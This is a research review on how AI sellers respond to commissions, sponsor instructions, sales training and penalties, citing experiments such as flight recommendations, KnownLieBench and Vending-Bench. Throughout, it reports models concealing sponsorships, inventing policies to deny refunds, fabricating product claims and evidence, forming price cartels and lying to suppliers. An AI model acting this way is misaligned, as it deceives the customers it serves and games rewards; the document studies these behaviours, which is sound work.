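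### When the seller is an AI

Monitoring an AI seller should be much cheaper than monitoring a salesperson. The telemarketing company had to phone donors one at a time, but an AI seller's operator can store every conversation and have another program compare each claim with the product details. An AI seller also has no morale to damage, so the worry about goodwill should not apply.

The chance of detection could therefore be close to 100%, but p in the seller's trade-off is the chance that someone who will penalise the operator catches it. An operator that profits from hidden charges can choose not to read its logs. This view predicts a large improvement if a regulator or a marketplace that pays refunds reads the conversations, but little improvement if only the operator reads them.

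It also predicts that if the operator checks only for false statements and still selects for conversion, omissions and paltering will increase. Under behaviour control, the operator would judge the AI seller by whether it asked when the traveller had to arrive, as well as by whether the traveller booked.

The credence goods game, which Erlei and Meub (2026) also ran with AI players in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, suggests that openness alone may not be enough to keep sellers honest. A travel site could show customers exactly what they bought and what each part cost, and many would still not know whether they needed it. Making the operator pay for unsuitable bookings should do more, if someone can prove they were unsuitable. Stored conversations could make this easier, because they show what the traveller asked for and what the AI seller left out.

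## Whether AI sellers respond to commission as people do

An operator can use the prompt to tell an AI seller which products to favour and how much each sale earns. Researchers have tested this more than any other way of giving a model a commercial incentive, because it requires no training. A request to favour a sponsor changes what many models recommend, but the size of the commission has little effect on most of them.

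### A cheap flight and a sponsored one

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, gave 23 language models the role of a travel assistant on a flight booking site. The researchers picked three sponsoring airlines at random and prompted the model to favour them. A customer asked for a flight from New York to Mumbai, and the model had to choose between two with similar schedules. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other cost $500 to $699.

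The request was mild, so a model could recommend the cheaper flight without disobeying a firm order. One version began "Please prioritize displaying flights", and two rewordings made no significant difference. Wu and colleagues ran 100 trials for each combination of model, type of customer and level of reasoning.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Among the more recent models, the rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 70% for Qwen 3 Next, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Claude 4.5 Opus never recommended the sponsored flight when it reasoned at length before answering, so its rate without that reasoning must have been about 56%. More advanced models treated customers better in the Claude and Gemini families and slightly better in the GPT family, but worse in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families.

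On average, models recommended the expensive sponsored flight to 64% of wealthy customers and 49% of poorer ones. The prompt described wealthy customers as, for example, neurosurgeons or senior attorneys, and poorer ones as fast food or warehouse workers. The gap was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 57 for Gemini 3 Pro, but only 2 for Claude 4.5 Opus. When models reasoned first, the gap widened. The rate rose by 17.5 points for wealthy customers and fell by 9 for poorer ones, though the fall could be due to chance.

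The two groups also had different reasons to travel. The wealthy customers were mostly going on holiday or visiting friends, while the others were dealing with problems such as a relative who had lost a carer. Some of the gap may reflect sympathy rather than a judgement about what each customer could afford.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and ten open-weight models that Wu and colleagues had not tested. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, with rates from 17% to 81%. These figures depend on which model grades the replies. When two other models graded the same replies, the average was 65% with one and 71% with the other. The experiments are therefore better evidence that many models favour sponsors than of how often they do.

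### Whether a higher commission matters

In a further test, Wu and colleagues added a sentence saying that the booking company would earn 1%, 10% or 20% of the price of a sponsored ticket. They also told the model how much money the customer had, from $400 to $200,000. They then fitted a formula to each model's choices:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheaper price − sponsored price) ÷ customer's money + γ × commission in dollars

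Log-odds are another way of writing a probability, with zero meaning 50%. The base rate, α, is the model's general tendency to recommend the sponsored flight. The second term is negative because the sponsored flight costs more, but it approaches zero as the customer gets richer. An extra $750 is 15% of a customer's money if they have $5,000, but less than 0.4% if they have $200,000. A model with a high β therefore recommends the sponsored flight more often to rich customers than to poor ones, and one with a high γ recommends it more often when the company earns more.

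Wu and colleagues appear to report the base rate as α converted back to a probability. It was above 70% for all 19 models that answered without reasoning, and above 50% for 12 of the 22 that answered with reasoning.

The researchers measured both β and γ in standard deviations, a unit of typical variation, so that the two could be compared. With reasoning, the median β was 0.54 and the median γ was 0.07. For a model with a 50% base rate, a change of one standard deviation in the customer's favour would raise the rate to 63%, while an increase of one standard deviation in commission would raise it to 52%. Three of the 22 models with reasoning and seven of the 19 without it recommended the sponsored flight less often as the commission rose. GPT-5.1 with reasoning responded to commission more strongly than the median model. Its γ of 0.35 implies an increase of roughly 20 percentage points between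 a 1% and a 20% commission.

Wu and colleagues caution that a model that already recommends the sponsored flight almost every time can't recommend it much more often when the commission rises. This is a serious problem for the results without reasoning. Grok-3, for example, had a base rate of about 100%, and its γ of 229 is not a sensible estimate because it so rarely chose the cheaper flight. But several models could have recommended the sponsored flight much more often and still barely responded to a higher commission. With reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 had a base rate of 43% and a γ of 0.03, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 45% and 0.07.

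Maier and colleagues found results in the same direction for GPT-3.5. Each figure is the share of 100 trials in which the model recommended the sponsored flight.

| Commission | Customer has $500 | $5,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 71% | 78% | 93% |
| 10% | 10% | 70% | 84% | 88% |
| 20% | 10% | 71% | 82% | 90% |

A higher commission gave the model no good reason to recommend the sponsored flight to a customer with $500, who could not afford it. But even when the customer had $5,000 and could afford the flight, the model's recommendation rate stayed at about 70% as the company's income from the sale rose from about $13 to $270.

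A model may respond weakly to the commission rate and still act to raise the company's income. The cheaper flight paid no commission, so a model that maximised only that income would choose the sponsored flight as readily at 1% as at 20%. The rate should matter only to a model that weighs the company's gain against the customer's loss. These models responded to the customer's loss but only weakly to the company's gain, which is harder to explain as careful weighing. They seem to have followed a simpler rule of favouring the sponsor, as instructed, unless the customer's loss was too large.

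Even this rule often failed. When customers could afford only the cheaper flight, models still recommended the sponsored one 21% of the time on average. When customers could afford neither flight, the average rose to 31.5%, and Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning recommended the sponsored flight to at least 93% of them. A human seller on commission would have little reason to do this, because a customer who can't pay earns the seller no commission.

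### True details and hidden sponsors

Wu and colleagues also tested a customer who had already chosen the cheaper flight and asked to book it, while the model still had instructions to favour the sponsors. Every model brought up the sponsored alternative in at least some conversations. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in all of them and GPT-5.1 in 88%.

The researchers used GPT-4o to grade the replies and detected no false statements about prices, flight times or stops. However, models that mentioned the sponsored flight concealed the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, and left out an unfavourable price 21% of the time. Some also praised the sponsored flight more than the one the customer wanted. An impartial assistant would have done this at most half the time, because the sponsors were chosen at random and their flights cost more.

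In a separate test of harmful products, Wu and colleagues told models to promote two payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost, when "necessary for the user's benefit". The customers had money problems, such as being a few hundred dollars short on rent or unable to pay for a brother's insulin.

| Model | Praised the sponsored flight more | Concealed the sponsorship | Recommended a payday lender |
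|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 93–97% | 35–38% | Over 60% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 53–77% | 61–76% | Over 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 18–51% | 81–99% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3–34% | 65–74% | Over 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0–4% | 95–100% | 0–1% |

The first two columns count only conversations in which the model brought up the sponsored flight, and the ranges cover different customers and levels of reasoning.

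Claude 4.5 Opus almost never recommended the lenders or overpraised the sponsored flight, but it hid the sponsorship more than any other model in the table. Grok 4.1 Fast gave the most biased praise but was the most open about the sponsorship. A buyer who knew only one of these results would misjudge either model. GPT-5.1 was also uneven. When given a maths problem and told to promote study websites, it solved the problem and never mentioned the websites, while Grok 4.1 Fast advertised them in 47% of replies and Claude in 25%.

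The loan results held up well in Maier and colleagues' replication. The open-weight models promoted payday lenders in 958 of 1,000 replies, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o did so in all 200. Maier and colleagues counted any mention of a lender as promotion, but their check of 30 replies suggested that fewer than 2% were warnings.

The concealment figures are less certain. GPT-4o classified a third of the open-weight models' replies as concealing a sponsorship, while another grader classified 5% that way. Graders had to judge whether a phrase such as "our partner airline" counts as disclosure, and they evidently disagreed on such cases.

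### Telling the model whose side to take

If a mild request can make a model favour the sponsor, another instruction might reverse the effect. Wu and colleagues added an instruction to serve only the customer, only the company, or both equally. Most models' recommendations shifted in the intended direction, but many models still recommended the sponsored flight to some customers when told to serve only the customer.

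The instruction backfired with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini. Both recommended the sponsored flight more often in all but one case, whichever side they were told to take, and their recommendation rates often exceeded 90% even when they were told to serve only the customer. Claude 4.5 Opus without extended reasoning recommended the sponsored flight much less often under every instruction, even when told to serve only the company.

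In Maier and colleagues' version, GPT-4o responded more predictably. The customer-only instruction reduced its rate from 45% to 26%. This helps, but an operator that promised impartial advice would still break that promise in about a quarter of conversations.

### Denying customers what they are owed

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, a test designed to separate a model's lies from its honest mistakes. The model plays a service agent, and a customer asks it for something, such as a refund to their card. Before the conversation, the same model determines from the company's policy and the customer's record whether the customer is entitled to the request. The test counts only the cases that the model answers correctly at this stage.

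The model then talks to the customer, played by another model, under one of three prompts. The control prompt gives it no conflicting incentive. The second gives it a business reason to prefer a different outcome, such as keeping the money in the company, but doesn't mention lying. The third tells it to deny the entitlement and invent an explanation. The test covers 112 cases in eight areas, including airline refunds, insurance claims and debt collection. The customer is owed something in 64 of them, and the other 48 test whether models can recognise a justified refusal.

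| Model | Lied with only a business incentive | Lied when told to |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 37% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 4% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 87% |
| Grok 4.3 | 24% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 38% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 86% |

Across all 18 models, the average lying rate was about 24% with the business incentive alone and 69% under instruction. Rates in the control never exceeded about 2%, so the incentive caused most of the lies in the incentive-only condition. The researchers did not vary the size of the incentive, so the test can't show whether a larger one would have produced more lies.

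Outside debt collection, between 82% and 96% of lies involved an invented policy, such as a rule against refunds on opened packages. In the flight experiment, by contrast, the models misled customers without stating anything false. The situation may explain some of the difference, because a travel assistant can promote an expensive flight without mentioning its sponsor, but a customer who asks for a refund expects a yes or a no. Direct questions had a similar effect in Schweitzer and Croson's negotiations between people, reducing omissions but possibly increasing outright lies.

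The headline rates may overstate how often models denied the entitlement, because they also count other false claims, such as an invented fee. Across 15 models with suitable records, the average rate under incentive alone was 22%. It fell to 15% when the researchers counted only lies in conversations where the model never revealed what the customer was owed.

Models lied about equally often whether the customer started out wary or trusting, but their lies worked much more often on trusting customers. Among the 11 models that lied most, 18% of lies to wary customers succeeded under incentive alone, compared with 58% of lies to trusting ones.

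### Points for sales and penalties for lies

Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, compared the effects of the reward, how far the prompt allowed manipulation, and how much the model could gain from it. They varied these factors over 13,590 runs in six settings. The paper appeared at a workshop of ICML, a machine learning conference.

In the sales setting, a buyer asked five factual questions about a product. Depending on the version, the prompt stated that performance was not tracked, that each sale earned 10 points, or that each sale earned 100 points and was the model's main measure of performance. The choice of version made little difference to the share of misleading or false answers. The quality of the product mattered almost nine times as much. In one conversation, a model selling a car that had done 150,000 kilometres gave the figure as 90,000.

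This fits the prediction that AI sellers become less accurate mainly when the truth would lose sales. But a model also has more to leave out when a product has several defects, so some of the effect may come from the questions rather than a motive to sell. The points test has the same limitation as the flight commissions, because multiplying a reward by ten gives a model no new reason to lie if lying has no downside.

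In the bargaining setting, two agents shared 100 tokens in proportion to the value each reported, so an agent could gain by exaggerating. Some runs subtracted a penalty from the score of an agent that misstated its value. The incentive had the largest effect of the three influences in this setting. When the penalty was large enough that an agent could never gain by lying, five of the six models almost stopped lying. Llama 3.3, the only model that did not reason before answering, hardly changed.

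The evidence suggests that models respond to a number when it changes which action scores best, and often ignore one that only makes an existing goal sound more important. Zaman and colleagues go further, concluding that stating an incentive in a prompt does nothing unless it changes the structure of the reward. That is too strong as a general rule, because some models in KnownLieBench lied far more when given a stated business incentive.

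Lie rates also depended on whether the prompt permitted lying. According to Zaman and colleagues, no model lied in the bargaining setting when the prompt required honesty. With no instruction either way, rates ranged from 1% for Llama 3.3 to 47% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the prompt called misrepresentation a legitimate tactic, rates ranged from 30% to 59%.

A model's behavior in one setting barely predicted its behavior in another. The average correlation between the models' rankings in different settings was 0.06, where 1 would mean the same order every time and 0 no relationship. Each correlation is very uncertain because there were only six models, but the result fits the inconsistent behavior of GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Opus across the flight and loan tests. It is unclear which versions the researchers tested, because the paper's technical list identifies "GPT-5.5" as GPT-5 and "DeepSeek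 V4 Pro" as DeepSeek-V3.2.

### Agents told to make as much money as possible

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, gives models a much stronger incentive than a line about commission. In its Vending-Bench 2 simulation, a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year and is scored on its final balance. The model sets prices, answers complaints and buys from suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In another version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models compete at the same location. The prompt for one such contest included a threat to shut down the less profitable agents, according to *Andon Labs*, a web page summarising an Anthropic safety report.

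BusinessDay reports that Claude Opus 4.6, told to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, earned $8,017, compared with $5,478 for Gemini 3. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude avoided paying refunds and coordinated prices with competitors. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) checks such agents' emails against the simulation's records. In one email, Opus 4.6 invited a rival to charge $3.00 for water to keep everyone's margins healthy.

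Later models have not become steadily more honest. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better overall than its predecessors but earned less, and that it still joined price cartels, though less than they did. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 then returned to some of the old tactics. It falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of another business simulation.

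Claude Opus 5 also invented competing quotes. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it broke 11 agreements with rivals across all its runs and refunded customers a total of only $8.54 in six Arena contests. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, it did not falsely promise refunds, as Opus 4.6 had, but it ignored complaints that deserved one. Days earlier, Anthropic had reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. Both findings could be right if the model is honest in ordinary tests but not in a contest that rewards only profit.

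*CoffeeBench* (2026), from Sakana AI and KPMG, includes newer models and has six agents run a coffee supply chain for 90 simulated days. Under pressure to meet performance targets, GPT-6 Astra proposed circular trades, in which companies pass goods around to inflate their reported revenue or profit. The trades needed a willing partner, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused to take part. The two models still earned by far the most, so Sonnet 5.5 did well despite refusing to cheat.

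These simulations show that recent models can devise dishonest tactics without anyone suggesting them. They are weaker evidence about the effects of commission, because the models' whole task was to make a profit and they often deceived suppliers and rivals rather than customers.

### How the predictions about pay and conscience did

On the pay view, an AI seller should steer buyers more as the commission rate rises, but most models in the flight experiment barely did so. Larkin's software salespeople, by contrast, changed their discounts in response to details of their pay scheme. Wu and colleagues chose the sponsors at random, so mistaken beliefs can't explain the models' steering either, and the request to favour the sponsors was enough to produce it.

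A cap on commission would therefore do little on its own to influence a model that gets its incentive from a prompt. Cutting the rate from 20% to 1% would hardly change what most of these models recommend, unless the operator responded by removing the request from the prompt. The pay view still explains why an operator would write such a request.

The experiments support the pay view more strongly when money or points make one action clearly better than another, as the bargaining penalties did. They don't settle whether AI sellers steer undecided buyers more than buyers with a firm preference. GPT-5.1 mentioned the sponsored flight to 88% of customers who had already chosen another and recommended it to 50% of those who hadn't chosen, but these figures aren't comparable because mentioning an alternative is a much smaller step than recommending it.

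Both predictions about conscience came true, but for different models. Many models resisted little when told to lie, as people who expect AI sellers to be worse than humans would predict. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 almost never lied even when told to, though many human employees might find it difficult to refuse if their jobs depended on it. Even less scrupulous models can lie less than pure profit-seeking would lead them to. In the simulated market of *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), sellers who cared only about profit would have advertised every poor product as a good one, since ratings affected neither sales nor prices, but the AI sellers did not always do so.

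The flight experiment also supports the concern that training against false statements does not reduce other kinds of misleading behaviour. Claude 4.5 Opus gave accurate prices and refused to recommend payday lenders, but almost never told customers that an airline had paid to be recommended.

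## Whether training an AI to sell teaches it to mislead

Commission can also affect an AI seller without any instruction in the prompt, if the operator trains it to sell or picks whichever version sells most. In several experiments, models trained only to sell or persuade became less honest. But the size of the effect varies greatly, and one AI seller trained on sales conversations made fewer unsupported claims than a general model.

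### How sales training works

Sales training reinforces whatever leads to a purchase. If a developer repeats it over several rounds, even a rare false claim can become common. Suppose a model writes 1,000 pitches for Fare A, and 50 of them happen to say, falsely, that the fare includes a suitcase. Of the honest pitches, 30% lead to a booking, compared with 50% of the false ones. The developer keeps the successful pitches, 285 honest and 25 false, and trains the model to write more like them. The share of false pitches rises from 5% to about 8%. If the odds are the number of false pitches for each honest one, every round changes them in the same way:

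new odds = old odds × (booking rate with the false claim ÷ booking rate without it)

Here the odds that a pitch contains the false claim grow by two-thirds each round. After six rounds more than half the pitches contain it, and after ten about 90% do.

Training would spread a true statement just as fast if it raised bookings as much, and it would not spread a lie that had no effect on bookings. A penalty can also stop a profitable lie. If the developer catches and discards 40% of the false pitches, only 30% of them survive the check and lead to a booking, so they no longer have an advantage. If the developer catches more than 40%, training will eventually eliminate the lie.

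### Product pitches before and after training

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, to write pitches for electronics sold on Amazon. For each of 1,024 products, each model wrote two pitches, and 20 simulated customers with different life stories chose between them. One training method taught the model to imitate the pitch most customers preferred. The other also taught it to predict what the customers thought of both pitches. El and Zou told the models to stay truthful, then tested them on 1,024 other products.

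| Model | Training method | Contests won against the untrained model | Pitches that misrepresented the product, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Imitate winners | 56.3% | 2.28% → 2.41% |
| Llama | Also predict thoughts | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Qwen | Imitate winners | 50.1% | 0.91% → 1.43% |
| Qwen | Also predict thoughts | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |

One product was a case for a Garmin watch. The untrained model's pitch didn't include what the case was made of. After the first kind of training, the pitch referred to "high-quality materials", and after the second it referred to soft silicone, which was not in the product details.

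In the paper's summary, El and Zou pair a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but they come from different training methods. The 14% is a relative increase. The share of misleading pitches rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more per thousand. El and Zou had another model grade the pitches three times, and in two of the three gradings the rate was 2.54% both before and after training. Qwen's misrepresentation increased more consistently, but its sales barely rose.

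The evidence is somewhat stronger with a second simulated audience, which El and Zou described by traits such as age and income instead of life stories. With the second training method, Llama's rate of misrepresentation rose from 2.4% to 3.6%, and the rate was higher in every grading after training than in any grading before it. Qwen won slightly more contests than Llama with this audience, but its rate of misrepresentation hardly rose.

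El and Zou also showed real people pairs of pitches, one from Llama before training and one from after. The participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), so what the model learned from simulated customers also worked on people. However, the participants never received the products and could not find out whether the pitches were true.

### Rewarding a change of mind

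More intensive training had a much larger effect in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026). Small Qwen models played prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey court. Each had a fixed list of evidence and three messages in which to persuade an AI juror to convict. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward depended only on how much the juror's stated probability of conviction rose.

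One model raised a sceptical juror's probability, which started at 10%, by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 afterwards. The number of invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The habit of inventing claims carried over to a test in which the models played sellers trying to get buyers to view a house, a task they had not been trained on.

Wei and colleagues then compared tactics across 8,800 conversations. Misrepresentation, invented evidence and pressing the juror to change their mind were among the tactics most strongly associated with success, but logical argument was also associated with it. The reward was the same whichever tactic worked, so training could reinforce whichever ones the model found first.

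Some of the invented claims may have been honest mistakes, since the models became worse during training at recognising such claims when asked whether they were true. But models taught to recognise them almost perfectly still used misleading tactics nearly as often. Directly penalising the tactics cut their use by more than half, though the models also gained less persuasive power.

The amount of training probably explains part of the difference between the two studies. El and Zou trained their models on one batch of winning pitches, while Wei and colleagues updated theirs 100 times, using fresh attempts each time. The tasks also differed, and a prosecutor with weak evidence may have more reason to make things up than a seller with a decent watch case.

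### Bargaining for profit

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of models haggle over everyday goods such as rice and bread. Each seller had a lowest acceptable price and each buyer a highest one. For up to six rounds, both sides sent a message and made an offer, and they traded at the midpoint if the buyer's offer was at least as high as the seller's. A judge model that knew both limits rated honesty and credulity from 0 to 4. For honesty, 0 meant an outright lie, 2 meant withholding information without misleading, and 4 meant help that went against the speaker's own interest.

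The five models tested were fairly dishonest even without training. When the seller knew both sides' price limits and the buyer knew only their own, sellers scored between 1.0 and 1.3 for honesty, and buyers between 2.2 and 2.6 for credulity. In a version where neither side knew the other's limit, Claude Opus 4.7 said it couldn't sell a loaf for less than $2.30 when its real limit was $1.32. Yet the sellers who knew both limits gained little from misleading buyers, who still got between 58% and 70% of the gains from trade.

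Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to sell. It made 16 attempts at each negotiation, and training reinforced the most profitable ones. They compared two training methods: GRPO, which strictly limits how far each step can change the model, and CISPO, which limits it less. They tested the trained sellers on untrained buyers who didn't know the seller's limit.

| Change after training | GRPO | CISPO |
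|---|---|---|
| Seller's honesty score | −0.44 | −0.72 |
| Price, as a share of the gap between the two limits | +35 points | +47 points |
| Negotiations ending in a deal | −13 points | −28 points |
| Seller's average profit, as a share of the gap | +31 points | +18 points |

Both sellers became less honest and more profitable, but the CISPO seller, which was the less honest of the two, earned less. It got higher prices but lost more than twice as many deals as the other seller. Its average price was slightly above the buyer's limit, so buyers would have done better to walk away and buy elsewhere. If the seller's limit were $1.00 and the buyer's $2.00, the average price would have been about $2.03.

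Bluffing about a price limit is normal in haggling and usually does less harm than hiding a defect. The fall in honesty may also partly reflect greedier offers, because the judge could see the offers and the wording of the messages hardly changed. In one negotiation over a bag of salt, an untrained seller spoke of a fair price and asked for $5.50. A version trained to play both buyer and seller also spoke of a fair price, but asked for $7.00. The buyer paid the trained seller $6.50, 33 cents above the buyer's limit. Checking only the messages for false statements would have turned up little wrong.

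### Simulated customers are too interested

All these models learned from simulated people, who cost much less than real customers. El and Zou's simulated customers had to choose one of two pitches, so they could not refuse both. Even simulated customers who can refuse may not do so often enough.

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) uses 2,790 conversations between an AI seller and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, who were parents seeking partners for their adult children. Of these customers, 793 paid. Chen gave a model the start of each conversation, asked it to write the customer's next message, and compared that message with the real one.

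The simulated messages were fairly accurate for customers who eventually bought. For those who didn't, 25% of the real messages showed resistance, but only 14% of the simulated ones did. Customers seemed to be considering a purchase in 22% of the real messages and 40% of the simulated ones. In one case, the real customer replied that they were busy, while the simulated customer asked how much the service cost.

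The error was largest after a sales pitch.

| What the AI seller had just done | Real customers considering a purchase | Simulated customers considering a purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Asked a neutral question | 4% | 5% |
| Pitched the service | 45% | 75% |
| Pushed to close the sale | 41% | 52% |

A developer who rewarded signs of interest from these simulated customers would teach the model to pitch too much. Telling the simulator that it could lose interest corrected the average but not the underlying error, because the simulator then resisted too much when playing customers who had bought in real life.

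Chen didn't train an AI seller on the simulated customers, so the effect on a seller's behaviour is a prediction. The simulator did not make non-buyers more likely to seem about to buy. Its error should therefore matter more when training rewards customers' interest or preference than when it rewards only completed purchases.

Simulated customers may also be too easy to lie to. El and Zou point out that real buyers have outside knowledge and can punish invented claims, so training on real sales might encourage fewer such claims. That would help only with lies that buyers detect before they pay.

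### AI sellers with real customers

Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, found that an AI chatbot raised sales without any sign of making customers less satisfied. In late 2023, a large cross-border online retailer gave the chatbot to some shoppers who asked for help before buying, while the others got an automatic message saying that no help was available. Among 44,614 shoppers, the chatbot raised sales by 16.3% and conversion by 21.7%. Returns over the following year did not rise significantly, and ratings did not get worse.

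The retailer also added AI-written descriptions to some of its product pages. Sales rose by 2.1% and the return rate fell by 3.9%. We would expect the return rate to rise if the descriptions made sales by promising features the products lacked, as the watch case pitch did.

These experiments compared AI with the retailer's usual service, not a model before and after sales training. Fang and colleagues also had no transcripts of the chatbot's conversations, so they couldn't separate the effect of informing shoppers from that of persuading them. Less experienced shoppers responded more strongly to the retailer's AI tools, perhaps because they needed information more or were easier to persuade.

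A trial of Javo provides the closest test of sales training on real customers. In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors across 100 websites to different kinds of service, including Javo, no agent, and an agent built on GPT-5.2. Tannenbaum founded and runs the company that sells Javo, and the study had no independent statistical review.

Javo first learned to imitate the sellers in real commercial conversations. It was then trained on 190,000 pairs of replies, to prefer those followed by progress towards a sale. The training also included 34,000 examples of limits, such as not offering unauthorised discounts and not making claims that the shop's catalogue didn't support.

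Revenue per visitor was 10% higher with Javo than with no agent. Among visitors who used the chat, Javo's conversion was 21.6% higher than the GPT-5.2 agent's. Human auditors checked 2,000 conversations from each agent without knowing which one they were reading.

| Measure | Javo | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Orders returned | 4.0% | 4.1% with no agent |
| Bookings cancelled | 11.9% | 12.2% with no agent |
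| Complaints per 1,000 visitors | 0.18 | 0.20 with no agent |
| Agent's messages with an unsupported claim | 0.15% | 0.56% with GPT-5.2 |
| Agent's messages with false urgency or similar pressure | 0.01% | 0.05% with GPT-5.2 |

A typical Javo conversation had eight messages. If the agent wrote half of them, about one conversation in 170 contained an unsupported claim. GPT-5.2's conversations typically had six messages, and the same calculation gives about one in 60.

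Javo seems to have sold more partly by finding out what visitors wanted. It asked about their needs before recommending anything in 82% of conversations, compared with 61% for GPT-5.2. Both agents had instructions to state only facts from the shop's data, and a filter checked their prices, discounts and policy statements before visitors saw them. The low error rates therefore reflect these safeguards as well as the models.

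Tannenbaum also tested a version of Javo trained without the examples of limits, though not on real customers. Its score for selling to simulated customers rose slightly, from 7.01 to 7.13 out of 10, which could be chance. But its success rate on a test of handling requests within a shop's policies fell from 73% to 58%. The underlying model had scored 65% before this training, so sales training without those examples seems to have made it worse at following rules. A model that ignores a shop's refund policy could easily mislead a customer about it, though the test doesn't measure lying directly.

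### What returns and complaints can miss

Returns and complaints reflect only the problems that customers notice, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that even unhappy customers may keep a product if sending it back is costly. An average return rate can also hide a high rate among the extra customers that an AI seller persuades. Suppose customers return 4.1% of a site's usual 1,000 orders, and an agent brings in 80 more orders. Even if customers returned 10% of the extra orders, the overall rate would rise only to about 4.5%. Tannenbaum had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to half a percentage point, so this increase could have counted as safe in the trial. The actual rate fell slightly, but that is weak evidence about the customers who bought only because of the agent.

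The chatbot experiment has the same problem. Only about 3,000 of the 44,614 shoppers bought anything, so the experiment could have missed a moderate rise in returns.

Reading the conversations helps, but auditors find only what they look for. Tannenbaum's auditors looked for unsupported claims, unauthorised offers, false urgency, invented reviews and several other faults. They did not check whether the seller left out an important fact, paltered or recommended an unsuitable product. An AI seller that recommended Fare A without mentioning the suitcase charge could have passed. The audit is good evidence that Javo rarely invented facts, but it can't show whether Javo's advice was balanced.

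### When selling more means misleading more

An operator that keeps whichever version sells most would sometimes choose the more misleading one and sometimes the more honest one.

| Versions compared | Version with the better sales result | How it differed from the other |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before and after training by El and Zou | After | Misrepresented products slightly more often |
| The two trained sellers in the bargaining experiment by Miceli-Barone and colleagues | GRPO | More honest |
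| Javo with and without examples of limits | Without, by a small margin | Worse at following shop policy |
| Javo and GPT-5.2 on real websites | Javo | Fewer unsupported claims |

Whether training an AI to sell teaches it to mislead depends largely on how many honest sales it has left to make. Suppose Fare A would suit 300 of 1,000 travellers, and an untrained AI seller sells it to 200 of those 300. Training could add up to 100 good sales, perhaps by teaching the model to ask when each traveller has to arrive. Any further sales would be to travellers who would be better off with another fare, and most of them would refuse Fare A if the AI described it honestly.

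The retailer in the chatbot experiment had offered these shoppers no help before they bought, so its chatbot could probably gain many sales honestly. The prosecutors' results also fit this explanation. After training with a neutral juror, the model invented evidence in 73% of trials, but with a sceptical juror it did so in almost all of them. If an operator keeps training an AI seller after it has won over the customers who suit the product, most of the remaining rewards come from selling to people who don't.

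## Whether reputation, monitoring and liability restrain AI sellers

In simulated markets, AI sellers usually misled buyers less when a false claim could cost them money. When buyers could recognise a seller that had cheated them, the effects were small and mixed. But outside a simulation, the operator pays the penalty, so it may never affect how the AI seller behaves.

### AI players in the credence goods game

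Erlei and Meub had GPT-5.1 play both roles in the game that Dulleck and colleagues ran with students, in which an expert can undertreat, overtreat or overcharge a buyer. Four AI experts competed for four AI buyers over either one round or 16. The prompt told one group of experts to maximise their own payoff, a second to care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, and a third to maximise the two players' combined payoff. A fourth group had no stated objective.

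In the one-round game with no rule, buyers stayed out unless the experts were maximising the combined payoff. Those experts attracted almost every buyer but set prices so low that they lost money.

When liability forced experts to solve the buyer's problem, every buyer entered the market, whatever the experts' objective. Experts who were selfish or had no objective still overcharged when they could. They typically charged 8 points, which left the buyer with 2, only slightly more than the 1.6 a buyer got by staying out.

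When buyers could see which treatment they received, selfish experts charged an average of 5 for the small treatment and 9 for the large one. These prices give equal profit margins and so remove the financial reason to cheat, but no buyers came. Experts with no objective charged 4 and 7, which made the small treatment more profitable, and every buyer came. If an expert always gives the small treatment at a price of 4, the buyer earns only 1 point on average. The AI buyers seem to have made the same mistake as the students, judging experts by their prices and ignoring the margins. Buyers were still right to avoid the selfish experts, because those experts planned to cheat even without a financial reason.

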